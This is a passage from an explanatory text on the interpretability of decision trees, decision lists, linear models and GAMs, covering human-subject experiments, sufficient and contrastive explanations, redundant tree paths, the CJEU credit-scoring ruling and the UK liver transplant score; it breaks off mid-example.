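Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared different types of model. They had 1,000 people work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each trained on artificial data with two to five features. For the regression and the network, a worksheet led participants through every multiplication and addition. They worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case, and then said what it would be if one feature changed, without a blank worksheet for redoing the sums. These are the shares of right answers among the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried:

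| Model | Answer for the case | "What if" answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the "what if" task for the network, participants did not do significantly better than guessing. The figures for logistic regression are also low, given that the equation had at most five features and came with instructions. If everyone who lost track guessed, only about 27 per cent of people followed the equation and 54 per cent followed the tree. A loan applicant with money at stake might take more care than a participant paid $3.50, but she would probably not have a worksheet to help her.

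Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of size that works for every type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs on a case. A tree takes three operations for each question and two at the leaf, so a path of five questions takes 17 and a path of ten takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations grew in every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the largest neural networks in the study were that big, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model rather than its size.

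The operation count also excludes everything off the path that a case takes through the tree. The full tree of depth 10 needs only 32 operations per case, well under 100, but nobody could take in all 1,023 of its questions. Operation counts are therefore a reasonable guide to the effort of checking one result, but they are almost useless for auditing the whole model.

Recent papers still use such counts instead of testing readers. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures how many of its explanations contain at most eight concepts. The limit of eight comes from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which people were most accurate with up to eight concepts and most often preferred fewer than 16. That study concerned explanations of image models, so the limit may not apply to point scores or trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the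 Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) count the nodes in a tree and the nonzero weights in an equation because, they argue, human judgements are nearly impossible to standardise across types of model.

### Large trees and compact neural networks

According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, deep trees, long rule lists and equations with very many features could all be less transparent than "comparatively compact neural networks", though whether that is right depends on what "compact" means.

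Suppose a network has two features and three hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The output is a weighted sum of what the three units pass on, plus another constant. Measured by the number of items a reader has to take in, the network is far smaller than the deep tree, with 13 numbers (nine weights and four constants) compared with 1,023 questions.

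But a network can be more complex than its number of weights suggests. Each unit is either on or off for a given case, and each combination of on and off turns the network into a different linear equation. With two features and three units there are at most seven such equations, which a patient reader could write out. A network with ten features and ten units has only 121 weights and constants, but it can contain up to 1,024 equations, as many as the deep tree has leaves. A network would therefore need very few hidden units, perhaps three or four, and not just few weights, to be easier to follow than a large tree.

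Even then, the parts of a tree are easier to describe. A node can test whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, whereas a hidden unit usually has no plain description. Slack and colleagues' participants did worse with a tiny network than with a tree, although this doesn't test the claim directly, because the trees were small too. The claim does mean that calling something a tree doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it. It has little bearing on the networks people usually call black boxes, which are vastly larger.

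### Finding smaller trees

Defenders reply that nobody needs to publish a tree with 1,024 leaves. Many trees are large because algorithms such as CART don't optimise them as a whole. Rudin says that modern methods can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. In the earlier comparison, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, while GOSDT, which optimises the whole tree, produced a more accurate one with 9.

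Billa and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, comparing 16 combinations of method and task on 216 real datasets, 79 of which had a yes-or-no outcome. On those 79, GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees and were slightly less accurate overall. So the reduction in size from the earlier example seems typical, but the gain in accuracy isn't. Billa and colleagues had already limited the ordinary trees to a depth of 6, which allows at most 127 nodes, because deeper trees would typically have had hundreds or thousands.

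GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train. That hardly matters to a hospital that trains a model once a year, but it could matter to a company that retrains every hour. GOSDT also works only with yes-or-no features, so someone first has to turn age or income into questions with cut-offs. The tree it finds is the best one for those cut-offs, but other cut-offs might allow a better or smaller tree.

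Small models don't work well for every task. In the same benchmark, most methods performed about equally well on yes-or-no outcomes, but on the 137 datasets where the outcome was a quantity, ordinary trees and linear models did clearly worse than the best methods. (GOSDT doesn't handle such outcomes.) One of the best was the explainable boosting machine, the type of GAM that Amsterdam used. Billa and colleagues classify it as decomposable instead of simulatable, meaning a reader can understand each curve but isn't expected to calculate the prediction by hand.

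The other was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the boosting machine's, so a compact model can sometimes capture a complicated relationship. However, it did relatively worse on datasets with more cases. Its formulas stayed very short even there, and Billa and colleagues suspect that its penalty on complexity kept it from finding finer patterns. The benchmark included no large neural networks or random forests, so it can't show how much accuracy the readable methods gave up.

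Rudin accepts that enormously complex neural networks far outperform simpler models on images and language. She thinks small models usually suffice for noisy tables of data, but says many of these problems still need more than a linear model, "but not much more".

### Small models with obscure features

Counting nodes or weights also leaves out any complexity inside the features. Suppose a lender replaces a 40-feature equation with a tree that has one split, on whether the applicant's "stability index" is above 0.7. The tree has only three nodes, but if the index is the old equation under a new name, the applicant understands no more than before. A fair measure of size would have to include the definition of every feature the reader doesn't already know.

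Sometimes the obscurity comes from routine data preparation. Billa and colleagues rescaled every numerical feature by subtracting its median and dividing by the spread of the middle half of its values. A tree trained on such data might split on whether income is above 0.4. The designers can easily convert that threshold back into money before they publish the tree, but they can't do the same for a feature that combines many measurements, like the geometric means in the superconductor data.

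In a survey by Piltaver and colleagues, people compared two versions of a decision tree on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much easier to understand. Replacing random names for the features, their values and the classes with meaningful ones received an average rating of 1.54. Having 4 leaves instead of 10 received 1.92, which isn't much more.

Combining features can also make a model easier to follow. Most lenders understand the ratio of debt to income, and using it may save several branches of a tree. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that when a combined feature is new to the reader, it has to save enough branches to justify the effort of understanding it. A feature that a bank's staff learned years ago may be new to an applicant.

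### A formula as a legal explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case of the woman refused a mobile phone contract, the judges had to decide whether giving her the whole calculation would count as an explanation. A court in Vienna had appointed an expert to say what the credit assessment firm had to give her. The expert included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. With these she could in principle have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

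The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in February 2025, when it ruled that neither a complex formula nor a list of every step was enough. It reasoned that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation so that they can contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the calculation is complicated, the firm therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the woman understand which of her data it used.

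The ruling leaves some doubt about whether disclosing a short model is enough. The judgment refers to a "complex" formula, which suggests that a simple table of points might be acceptable. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), says more broadly that merely communicating an algorithm isn't enough, but the release isn't an official statement of the law. A table of twelve criteria could well be concise and intelligible if the criteria are familiar, but probably not if they are unexplained indices. In response to the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring.

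The Court suggested telling the woman how far different data would have changed her result. That means answering a "what if" question, the kind that participants in Lage and colleagues' study found harder than working out a prediction, even with all the rules in front of them. A lender with a computer can answer such a question almost instantly, so it makes sense for the lender to do that work, even if the model is short enough to publish in full.

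## Why a path through a tree is not the reason for its answer

An applicant who is refused a loan will probably ask why before she asks what different data would have changed the decision. If the lender used a decision tree, the obvious reply is to read out her path, meaning each question on the way to her result and her answer to it. The path correctly records how the tree reached the result, but it can include facts that made no difference to that result. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability, and *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that researchers have widely assumed that the path explains the prediction.

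### Sufficient reasons and smallest changes

Let κ(x) be the model's answer for a case x, and let v be the applicant's own case, with the answer κ(v) = c. A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for that answer if

κ(x) = c for every case x that has the same values as v on all the features in S

and if this stops being true when any feature leaves the set. In other words, these facts about her fix the answer whatever the rest of her file contains, and none of them is superfluous. (Researchers also call this an abductive explanation.) A sufficient reason is smallest only in the sense that nothing can come out of it. Another sufficient reason for the same answer may have fewer features.

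Its counterpart is the *smallest change* that could alter the answer, also called a contrastive explanation. This is a set of features whose values could be changed, with all other features left alone, to produce a different answer, where no smaller set contained in it would do. Such a change alters the model's answer but may not make the applicant any more able to repay.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every smallest change that alters the answer. If they shared none, the change would leave the whole reason in place, and the answer would stay the same.

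### A tree for tic-tac-toe

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, use a tree that predicts whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. It came from OSDT, a forerunner of the GOSDT algorithm. The tree looks at only five squares:

- If X has the centre, predict a win.
- If not, but X has the top left corner, ask about the bottom left and then the top right. Predict a win if X has either of them, and no win otherwise.
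- If X has neither the centre nor the top left, ask about the bottom right. If X lacks that too, predict no win. If X has it, ask about the bottom left and top right as before.

Suppose X has the bottom right and top right corners but none of the other three squares. The path to the predicted win goes through all five questions. Yet those two corners are enough to determine the answer, because with them the tree predicts a win for every combination of the other three squares.

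| Centre | Top left | Bottom left | Last question asked | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Top right | Win |
| No | No | Yes | Bottom left | Win |
| No | Yes | No | Top right | Win |
| No | Yes | Yes | Bottom left | Win |
| Yes | No | No | Centre | Win |
| Yes | No | Yes | Centre | Win |
| Yes | Yes | No | Centre | Win |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Centre | Win |

Both corners are needed, because removing X from either would change the prediction to no win. The other three facts on the path would make strange reasons. One of them is that X lacks the centre, which does little to explain why X should have won.

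Now suppose X has only the bottom right corner. The tree predicts no win, again after five questions. The sufficient reason is that X lacks the centre, the bottom left and the top right. Adding any one of those would reverse the prediction, while changing either of the other two squares on the path alone would not affect it.

An answer can also have several sufficient reasons. If X has all four corners but not the centre, the path stops after checking the centre, top left and bottom left. The two left-hand corners are a sufficient reason, but so is any other pair of neighbouring corners. Removing X from the top left would therefore not change the prediction, but removing it from two diagonally opposite corners would. A sufficient reason shows what was enough for the answer, but people may also need to know the smallest changes that would alter it.

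### Rules that have to stay off

The natural way to explain a decision list's answer is to cite the condition of the rule that fired. That condition can leave out part of the reason, or include more than is needed. In the four-rule list from the previous section, the second rule refuses applicants with three or more late payments. For an applicant who earns 50,000, the late payments alone are not a sufficient reason. The reason must also include her income, because someone with the same record who earned 90,000 would meet the first rule and be accepted.

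Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a harder example. With letters for its yes-or-no features, and "accept" and "refuse" for its two answers, their list runs:

1. If A and C, accept.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, accept.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, refuse.
5. Otherwise, if neither A nor C, accept.
6. Otherwise, if F, refuse.
7. Otherwise, accept.

Rule 2 applies to a person who has B, D and F but not A or C, so the answer is to refuse. But B, D and F alone don't guarantee that answer, because a person who also had A and C would meet rule 1.

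Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest a recipe that someone could follow by hand. It starts with the condition of the rule that fired. Then, for each earlier rule that gives a different answer, it adds the first part of that rule's condition that the person fails. Here it adds the absence of A, which keeps rule 1 from firing. The result is "B, D and F, but not A", and no part of it can be removed.

A shorter reason, "D and F, but not C", is also sufficient. The absence of C is enough to keep rules 1 and 3 from firing. B is then unnecessary, because a person without B would match neither rule 2 nor rule 3 but would match rule 4, which gives the same answer. This shorter reason leaves out part of the condition of the rule that fired, and to find it a reader has to check the rules after that one as well as those before it.

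The smallest changes are no easier to spot. The person could lose D, lose F, gain both A and C, or gain C and lose B.

### How long a path can get

A path through a tree can contain any number of redundant features. Izza and colleagues prove this with a simple task, where the answer is yes if at least one of m features is present. For example, a clinic might refer patients who have any of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time. If a sign is present, the path ends with a referral; otherwise, the same task remains with one sign fewer. A patient who has only the last sign tested has a path with ten features, although that sign alone is enough for a referral.

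The argument holds for any order of the questions, and every tree that gets every case right has such a path. Better algorithms for finding small trees therefore can't remove the problem in general. Izza and colleagues also prove that only a restricted class of trees has no redundant paths, and argue that such trees are unlikely in practice.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether a decision list's answer can be changed at all, by altering any of the features, is *NP-complete*. A computer can easily check a proposed change by running the list. But a fast method for telling, for every possible list, whether such a change exists would also provide a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.) Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

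In simplified form, the proof turns a logic puzzle into a list of rules. The puzzle has many requirements, each of which can be met in three ways, but meeting one can rule out ways of meeting another. Every rule but the last refuses applicants who fail a particular requirement, and the last accepts everyone else. To learn whether any application could succeed, a refused applicant has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution.

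Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that people can't realistically answer such questions by hand. The theorem gives only limited support for that, because it concerns a method that would work for lists of any length, and a person can easily handle a list of four rules. A lender will normally know that some change would work, because it has accepted other people, but the applicant needs a smallest change. Finding one is also hard for decision lists in general, although existing programs do it quickly on the lists that people have tried.

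### Shortening a path by computer

Trees are easier. Izza and colleagues give several fast algorithms for finding a sufficient reason within a path. The simplest one works like this:

1. Fix all the features on the path at the person's values and let the features off the path take any value.
2. Free one of the fixed features, so that it can take any value too.
3. Look for an end point with a different answer that the case could now reach. If there is one, fix the feature again. If there is none, leave it free.
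4. Do the same for each remaining feature. The ones still fixed at the end are a sufficient reason.

The tic-tac-toe tree has three end points that predict no win. One can be reached only if X doesn't hold the bottom right corner, and the other two only if X doesn't hold the top right. When X holds both corners, a case can't reach any of the three, so the algorithm lets the other squares take any value.

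If a path contains several sufficient reasons, which one the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries the features. Finding the one with the fewest features is NP-hard, even for trees. But all the smallest changes that would alter a tree's answer are easy to compute, because each path to a different answer gives at most one of them.

Shortening a path can also produce a more useful range of values. Izza and colleagues examine Rudin and colleagues' published tree for predicting reoffending. On one of its paths, people aged 25 or under with two or three prior offences and no juvenile crimes are predicted to reoffend. The juvenile record is redundant, since people of that age with the same priors who do have juvenile crimes get the same prediction. Being 25 or under with two or three priors is therefore enough for the prediction, and this description covers far more people than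 one defendant's exact age and record.

### Overlaps and gaps in unordered rules

The rules in a decision set have no order, so there are no earlier rules to account for, but the set may not give a single answer to explain. Suppose a lender has only two rules, which are to refuse anyone with three or more late payments and to accept anyone with five years in the same job. An applicant who meets both conditions gets two contradictory answers, and one who meets neither gets none.

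A default answer would handle cases that no other rule covers, but the reason for that answer is that every other rule failed to apply, and this may involve a feature from each of them. Rules that never conflict in the training data can still conflict for a new applicant with a combination of features that no past applicant had. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method for learning decision sets that guaranteed rules without conflicts or gaps.

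One way to avoid this is to start from a tree. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, Huang and Marques-Silva replace each path with a sufficient reason taken from it and delete duplicates. Every case still meets the shortened version of its path, so the rules cover every case. Each shortened rule also guarantees the tree's answer, so two rules with different answers can never apply to the same case.

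Applied to the tic-tac-toe tree, this turns eight paths with 29 conditions into seven rules with 15:

- If X has the centre, predict a win.
- If X has two neighbouring corners, predict a win. (This is four rules, one for each side of the board.)
- If X lacks the centre, the top left and the bottom right, predict no win.
- If X lacks the centre, the bottom left and the top right, predict no win.

The tree computes exactly the same thing. But it checks the corners in an order that depends on the earlier results, so few people would notice from its branches that it treats all four sides of the board alike.

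Huang and Marques-Silva tried the conversion on trees for 44 datasets. On average, it reduced 74 paths to 66 rules and 566 conditions to 423. The average path lost 46 per cent of its conditions in one dataset but only about 3 per cent in several others.

### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees that two programs built for 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) searches for accurate trees, here with at most six questions on a path. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) usually grew deeper trees. The journal article repeats IAI's figures for individual datasets where ITI's should be, but ITI's figures appear in an earlier version, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020).

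| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a redundant feature, average over all datasets | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible cases that follow such a path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Paths with a redundant feature, COMPAS data | 17% | 66% |
| Paths with a redundant feature, handwritten digits | 0% | 25% |

The second row counts every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has, so it doesn't measure what share of actual applicants or patients would get a redundant path.

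In the 30 datasets that the earlier version lists, the average share of unnecessary features in a redundant path ranged from 9 to 65 per cent. Some very deep trees had more striking cases. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 conditions, although five or six features were enough to determine the answer. Comparing conditions with features exaggerates the saving somewhat, because the dataset has only 21 features and the path must test some of them repeatedly.

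Small trees also had redundant paths. In four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant. These trees have only five to nine paths each, so they contain few unnecessary facts. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, the oldest from 1982, and every one has at least one redundant path.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev extended the measurements to decision lists trained with CN2, an algorithm from the late 1980s. They used their method to produce an explanation for each case, then had a program remove any conditions it could. In the worst dataset, the program removed about half of the conditions from the average explanation. The equivalent figure for IAI's trees was about 60 per cent. In many datasets, though, the program could remove nothing from at least some of the explanations.

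### Must a readable model be explained?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude in their subtitle that "interpretable ML models must be explained". They call a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and, without a computer's help, find a sufficient reason for its answer that includes no superfluous features. They think people generally can't do this, even for trees and lists, so they want a program to do it.

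That is a strict standard. A path is a correct explanation in the sense that anyone with the same answers to the same questions gets the same result. Its only logical fault is that it can be longer than necessary. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that their conclusion depends on assuming that brevity matters. They reply that it must matter, because otherwise a person's entire file would count as an explanation. This is a good argument for some brevity, but it doesn't show that one unnecessary fact makes an explanation fail. A path with five facts, three of them redundant, is still much easier to use than a file with a hundred.

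The claim about people also lacks direct evidence. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think most people could not find the two-corner reason by looking at the tic-tac-toe tree. They may well be right, but their experiments, like those of Izza and colleagues, ran programs on datasets and had no human participants, so none of these results shows that redundant facts mislead anyone.

The speed of the algorithms supports the case for transparent models. Removing the redundancy from one of IAI's trees took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For several other types of model, finding a sufficient reason is computationally hard. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count this as a reason to use trees and rules in high-risk settings. A hospital that publishes a tree could publish the shortened reasons with it.

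*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)*, by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, examines a tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis. One path to a positive diagnosis tests the patient's age, small spots of bleeding under the skin, a stiff neck, vomiting, and a "zone" coded 0, 1 or 2. A doctor who read this path would think that the diagnosis took account of three symptoms. In fact, every patient who is over five years old and in zone 0 gets the diagnosis, whatever their symptoms are. The designers may have meant the tree only for patients whom doctors already suspect of having meningitis, which would make this less absurd. Still, a hospital would want to know this before using the tree, and the full path doesn't show it.

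### Contesting a decision

Redundant facts can do more harm when someone wants to challenge a result. Suppose a lender uses a tree with the same shape as the tic-tac-toe tree. It accepts anyone with a guarantor. It also accepts anyone who has either five years in the same job or some savings, and either low card balances or few recent credit applications. The lender refuses a woman who has savings but, according to her file, meets none of the other four conditions, and its letter lists all five facts on her path.

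The letter gives five reasons, one of which is that she has been in her job for less than five years. This is wrong, so she spends two weeks getting a statement from her employer. The lender corrects the record, runs the tree again and refuses her again, because her savings had already met that requirement. She would have been approved if she had instead shown that the lender was wrong about her balances or her recent applications, or that a guarantor was missing from the file. Any one of these would have been enough, but someone who reads five reasons could easily assume that she has to disprove them all, and give up.

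A redundant reason can also hide grounds for complaint. If a refusal letter lists income, job, savings and district, the applicant may not suspect that her district alone was enough for the refusal. A sufficient reason would list only her district, and she could then ask whether it is a proxy for ethnicity.

A single sufficient reason can also mislead the applicant. When there are several, the lender can choose which to give her, and may prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. Even if she disproves it, another may still support the refusal. The list of smallest changes is more useful for an appeal, and is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the case of the refused phone contract. In the savings example, the lender could tell her that a guarantor, low balances or few recent applications would each have been enough for approval.

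## What experiments show about people reading transparent models

Much of the case against transparent models, including the research on redundant paths, is about the models and not their readers. A weight can be unstable, or a path too long, without misleading any reader. The experiments on model size mostly tested whether people could follow a calculation. Other experiments have tested whether seeing the calculation helps people use a model well, and whether it helps them notice when the model is wrong.

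### Pricing apartments with and without the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version had two features:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

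The other version kept those two weights and added six features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Each version explained 82 per cent of the variance in prices. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment and the model's prediction, but only some saw the weights. For ordinary apartments, the researchers picked only cases where the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

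In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. A fifth group worked without a model. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
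|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were best at guessing the model's output. Those who saw eight did worse on average than people who saw none. One of the eight, a negative weight on total rooms, may have puzzled them. It was there to account for the correlation between bedrooms and bathrooms, but a reader could easily take it for a mistake.

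The researchers expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, but found no significant difference. Following the model would have helped participants, since it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last two apartments tested how people respond when the model is badly wrong. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for about $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. People with any model priced this apartment less accurately than people with none, and those who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million. It had no real selling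 price, but the researchers were confident that this was too high. People who had seen the weights stayed closer to the model's figure than those who hadn't.

That surprised the researchers, who had expected seeing the weights to help people catch such mistakes. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave similar results.

### Information overload and a warning that helped

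In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-feature model with visible weights again had no significant advantage over the eight-feature model with hidden ones. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who didn't.

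Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's output when they gave their final estimate, and may have stayed close to it. Anyone who could work out the output well would then have started from a price that was too high. (People with a hidden model seem to have guessed lower because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.) The other reason is *information overload*, meaning that details on the screen drew attention away from the apartment itself. People who had already priced every apartment would have looked at each one more carefully.

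The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants also saw a message that pointed out any unusual combination of features. For the apartment with three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million, the average estimates were:

| | Weights shown | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
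| Message about the unusual layout | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without the message, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the mistake. With it, the difference disappeared.

This fits the overload account but doesn't establish it. If too much detail were the problem, people should have found the mistake harder to correct with eight visible weights than with two, but the number of features had no strong effect. The weights may instead have made the price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each add $1.05 million, and someone who has just followed that sum may find the total more believable. A message that the layout is unusual would weaken that impression too. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

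Whichever is right, a warning looks like an easy remedy. Other warnings have worked, including Tešić and Hahn's note that correlations need not be causes, and the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested in 2026. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them.

Outside an experiment, though, something has to identify the unusual cases. The researchers propose training a second model to do this, but that model could also make mistakes. A model can also be badly wrong about an ordinary case. Asthma is common, so a message about unusual inputs would probably not have protected the pneumonia patients with asthma.

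The experiments provide only weak evidence that seeing a model's workings makes laypeople overconfident. In the first experiment, people who saw a model's two weights rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people given an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. The second experiment found no significant difference.

### Data scientists reading GAM plots

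In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested people who build models for a living. They planted several faults in American census records used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The predictions then jumped at age 38.

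Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model trained on it. Six used a GAM. The other five used a more complex model made of many trees, with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The two models were about equally accurate. The researchers asked about each problem area in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

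| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit current predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

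An experienced analyst could suspect the two most noticed problems without looking at a plot. The repeated education feature is another case of correlated features, since each copy looks less important than education really is. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants also trusted the software because it was public and widely used.

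Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half of them saw some plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they paid some attention to the content. But about two-thirds of all participants still rated the model ready for use, and the rearranged names made no significant difference to that rating.

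Few participants could say what the vertical scale measured on a GAM's curves or on the similar plots from SHAP. For a GAM's curves, it measures a contribution to the log-odds. Only 1.9 per cent described the scale accurately, and another 7.5 per cent were partly accurate. About 43 per cent just repeated the label, and nearly half were wrong. Many thought the scale showed the model's predictions or the outcomes themselves.

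This is probably the best evidence that readers think a display shows more than it does. But the same survey supports the defenders of transparent models. Respondents who used the GAM answered more questions about the plots correctly, with less mental effort, than those who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the feature names were wrong. Caruana, a leading advocate of GAMs, co-wrote the paper, though the team had registered these comparisons in advance. The two tools also draw their plots differently, which may explain some of the GAM's advantage.

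### Black boxes with explanations, and regression tables

Other evidence on that comparison is less favourable to simple models. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked people to work with models in two public policy settings. Some were simple models that researchers usually call interpretable, and others were black boxes. Participants tried to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and rated how well they thought they understood it. Bell and colleagues did not find that the simple models were easier to explain. They suggest that simple models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model may confuse people.

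Even experts in linear models can misjudge what the weights imply. Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The Illusion of Predictability*, showed regression results to 257 academic economists and asked how likely various outcomes were for given values of a feature. Economists who saw the usual table of statistics thought the outcomes were much more predictable than they were, because many ignored the noise. Adding graphs to the table didn't help, and the economists who saw only the graphs did best.

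The hospital example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a blood marker adds one day to a patient's stay for every standard deviation above average, with a standard error of 0.2 days. The estimate is five standard errors from zero, so the effect is clearly real. But the noise in individual stays has a standard deviation of 2 days, so a patient whose marker is one standard deviation above average has only a 69 per cent chance of staying longer than average. The chance reaches 95 per cent only when the marker is about 3.3 standard deviations above average, and almost no patient has a marker that high.

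A doctor who sees a precise weight in a model could easily be far too sure of her patient's outcome. Standard errors don't prevent this, because they describe uncertainty about the average effect, not about one person's outcome.

### The UK's liver transplant score

Real models stay in use for years, with far more at stake than a fee for an online task. Since 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient is first in line for many donated livers. NHSBT (NHS Blood and Transplant), the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference:

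score = estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. At launch, the score used 7 characteristics of the donor and 21 of the patient, according to NHSBT's *FAQs for National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018). In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how statisticians built the two survival models from national records and simulated liver allocation on a separate group of patients.

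The models nevertheless had a serious fault. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This made an offer less likely, because the score treated cancer as improving survival without a transplant. The median relative effect was 2.08 for a small tumour and 1.49 for a large one, where 1 would mean no effect. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill.

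Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score consists of regression models, which researchers usually call interpretable. But separate equations were fitted to patients with and without cancer, so there was no single weight for cancer that could have the wrong sign. The equations also start from different reference patients. NHSBT used a 51-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 62 for the group without cancer, and a 57-year-old man with a level of 22 for the group with cancer. Bilirubin rises as the liver fails, so the reference patient with cancer had the healthier liver.

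Suppose the following equations gave the expected years of life without a transplant over the next five years. The reference levels of bilirubin are real, but the other numbers are invented.

- Without cancer: 2.0 − 0.015 × (bilirubin − 62)
- With cancer: 3.0 − 0.01 × (bilirubin − 22) − 0.2 × (tumours − 1)

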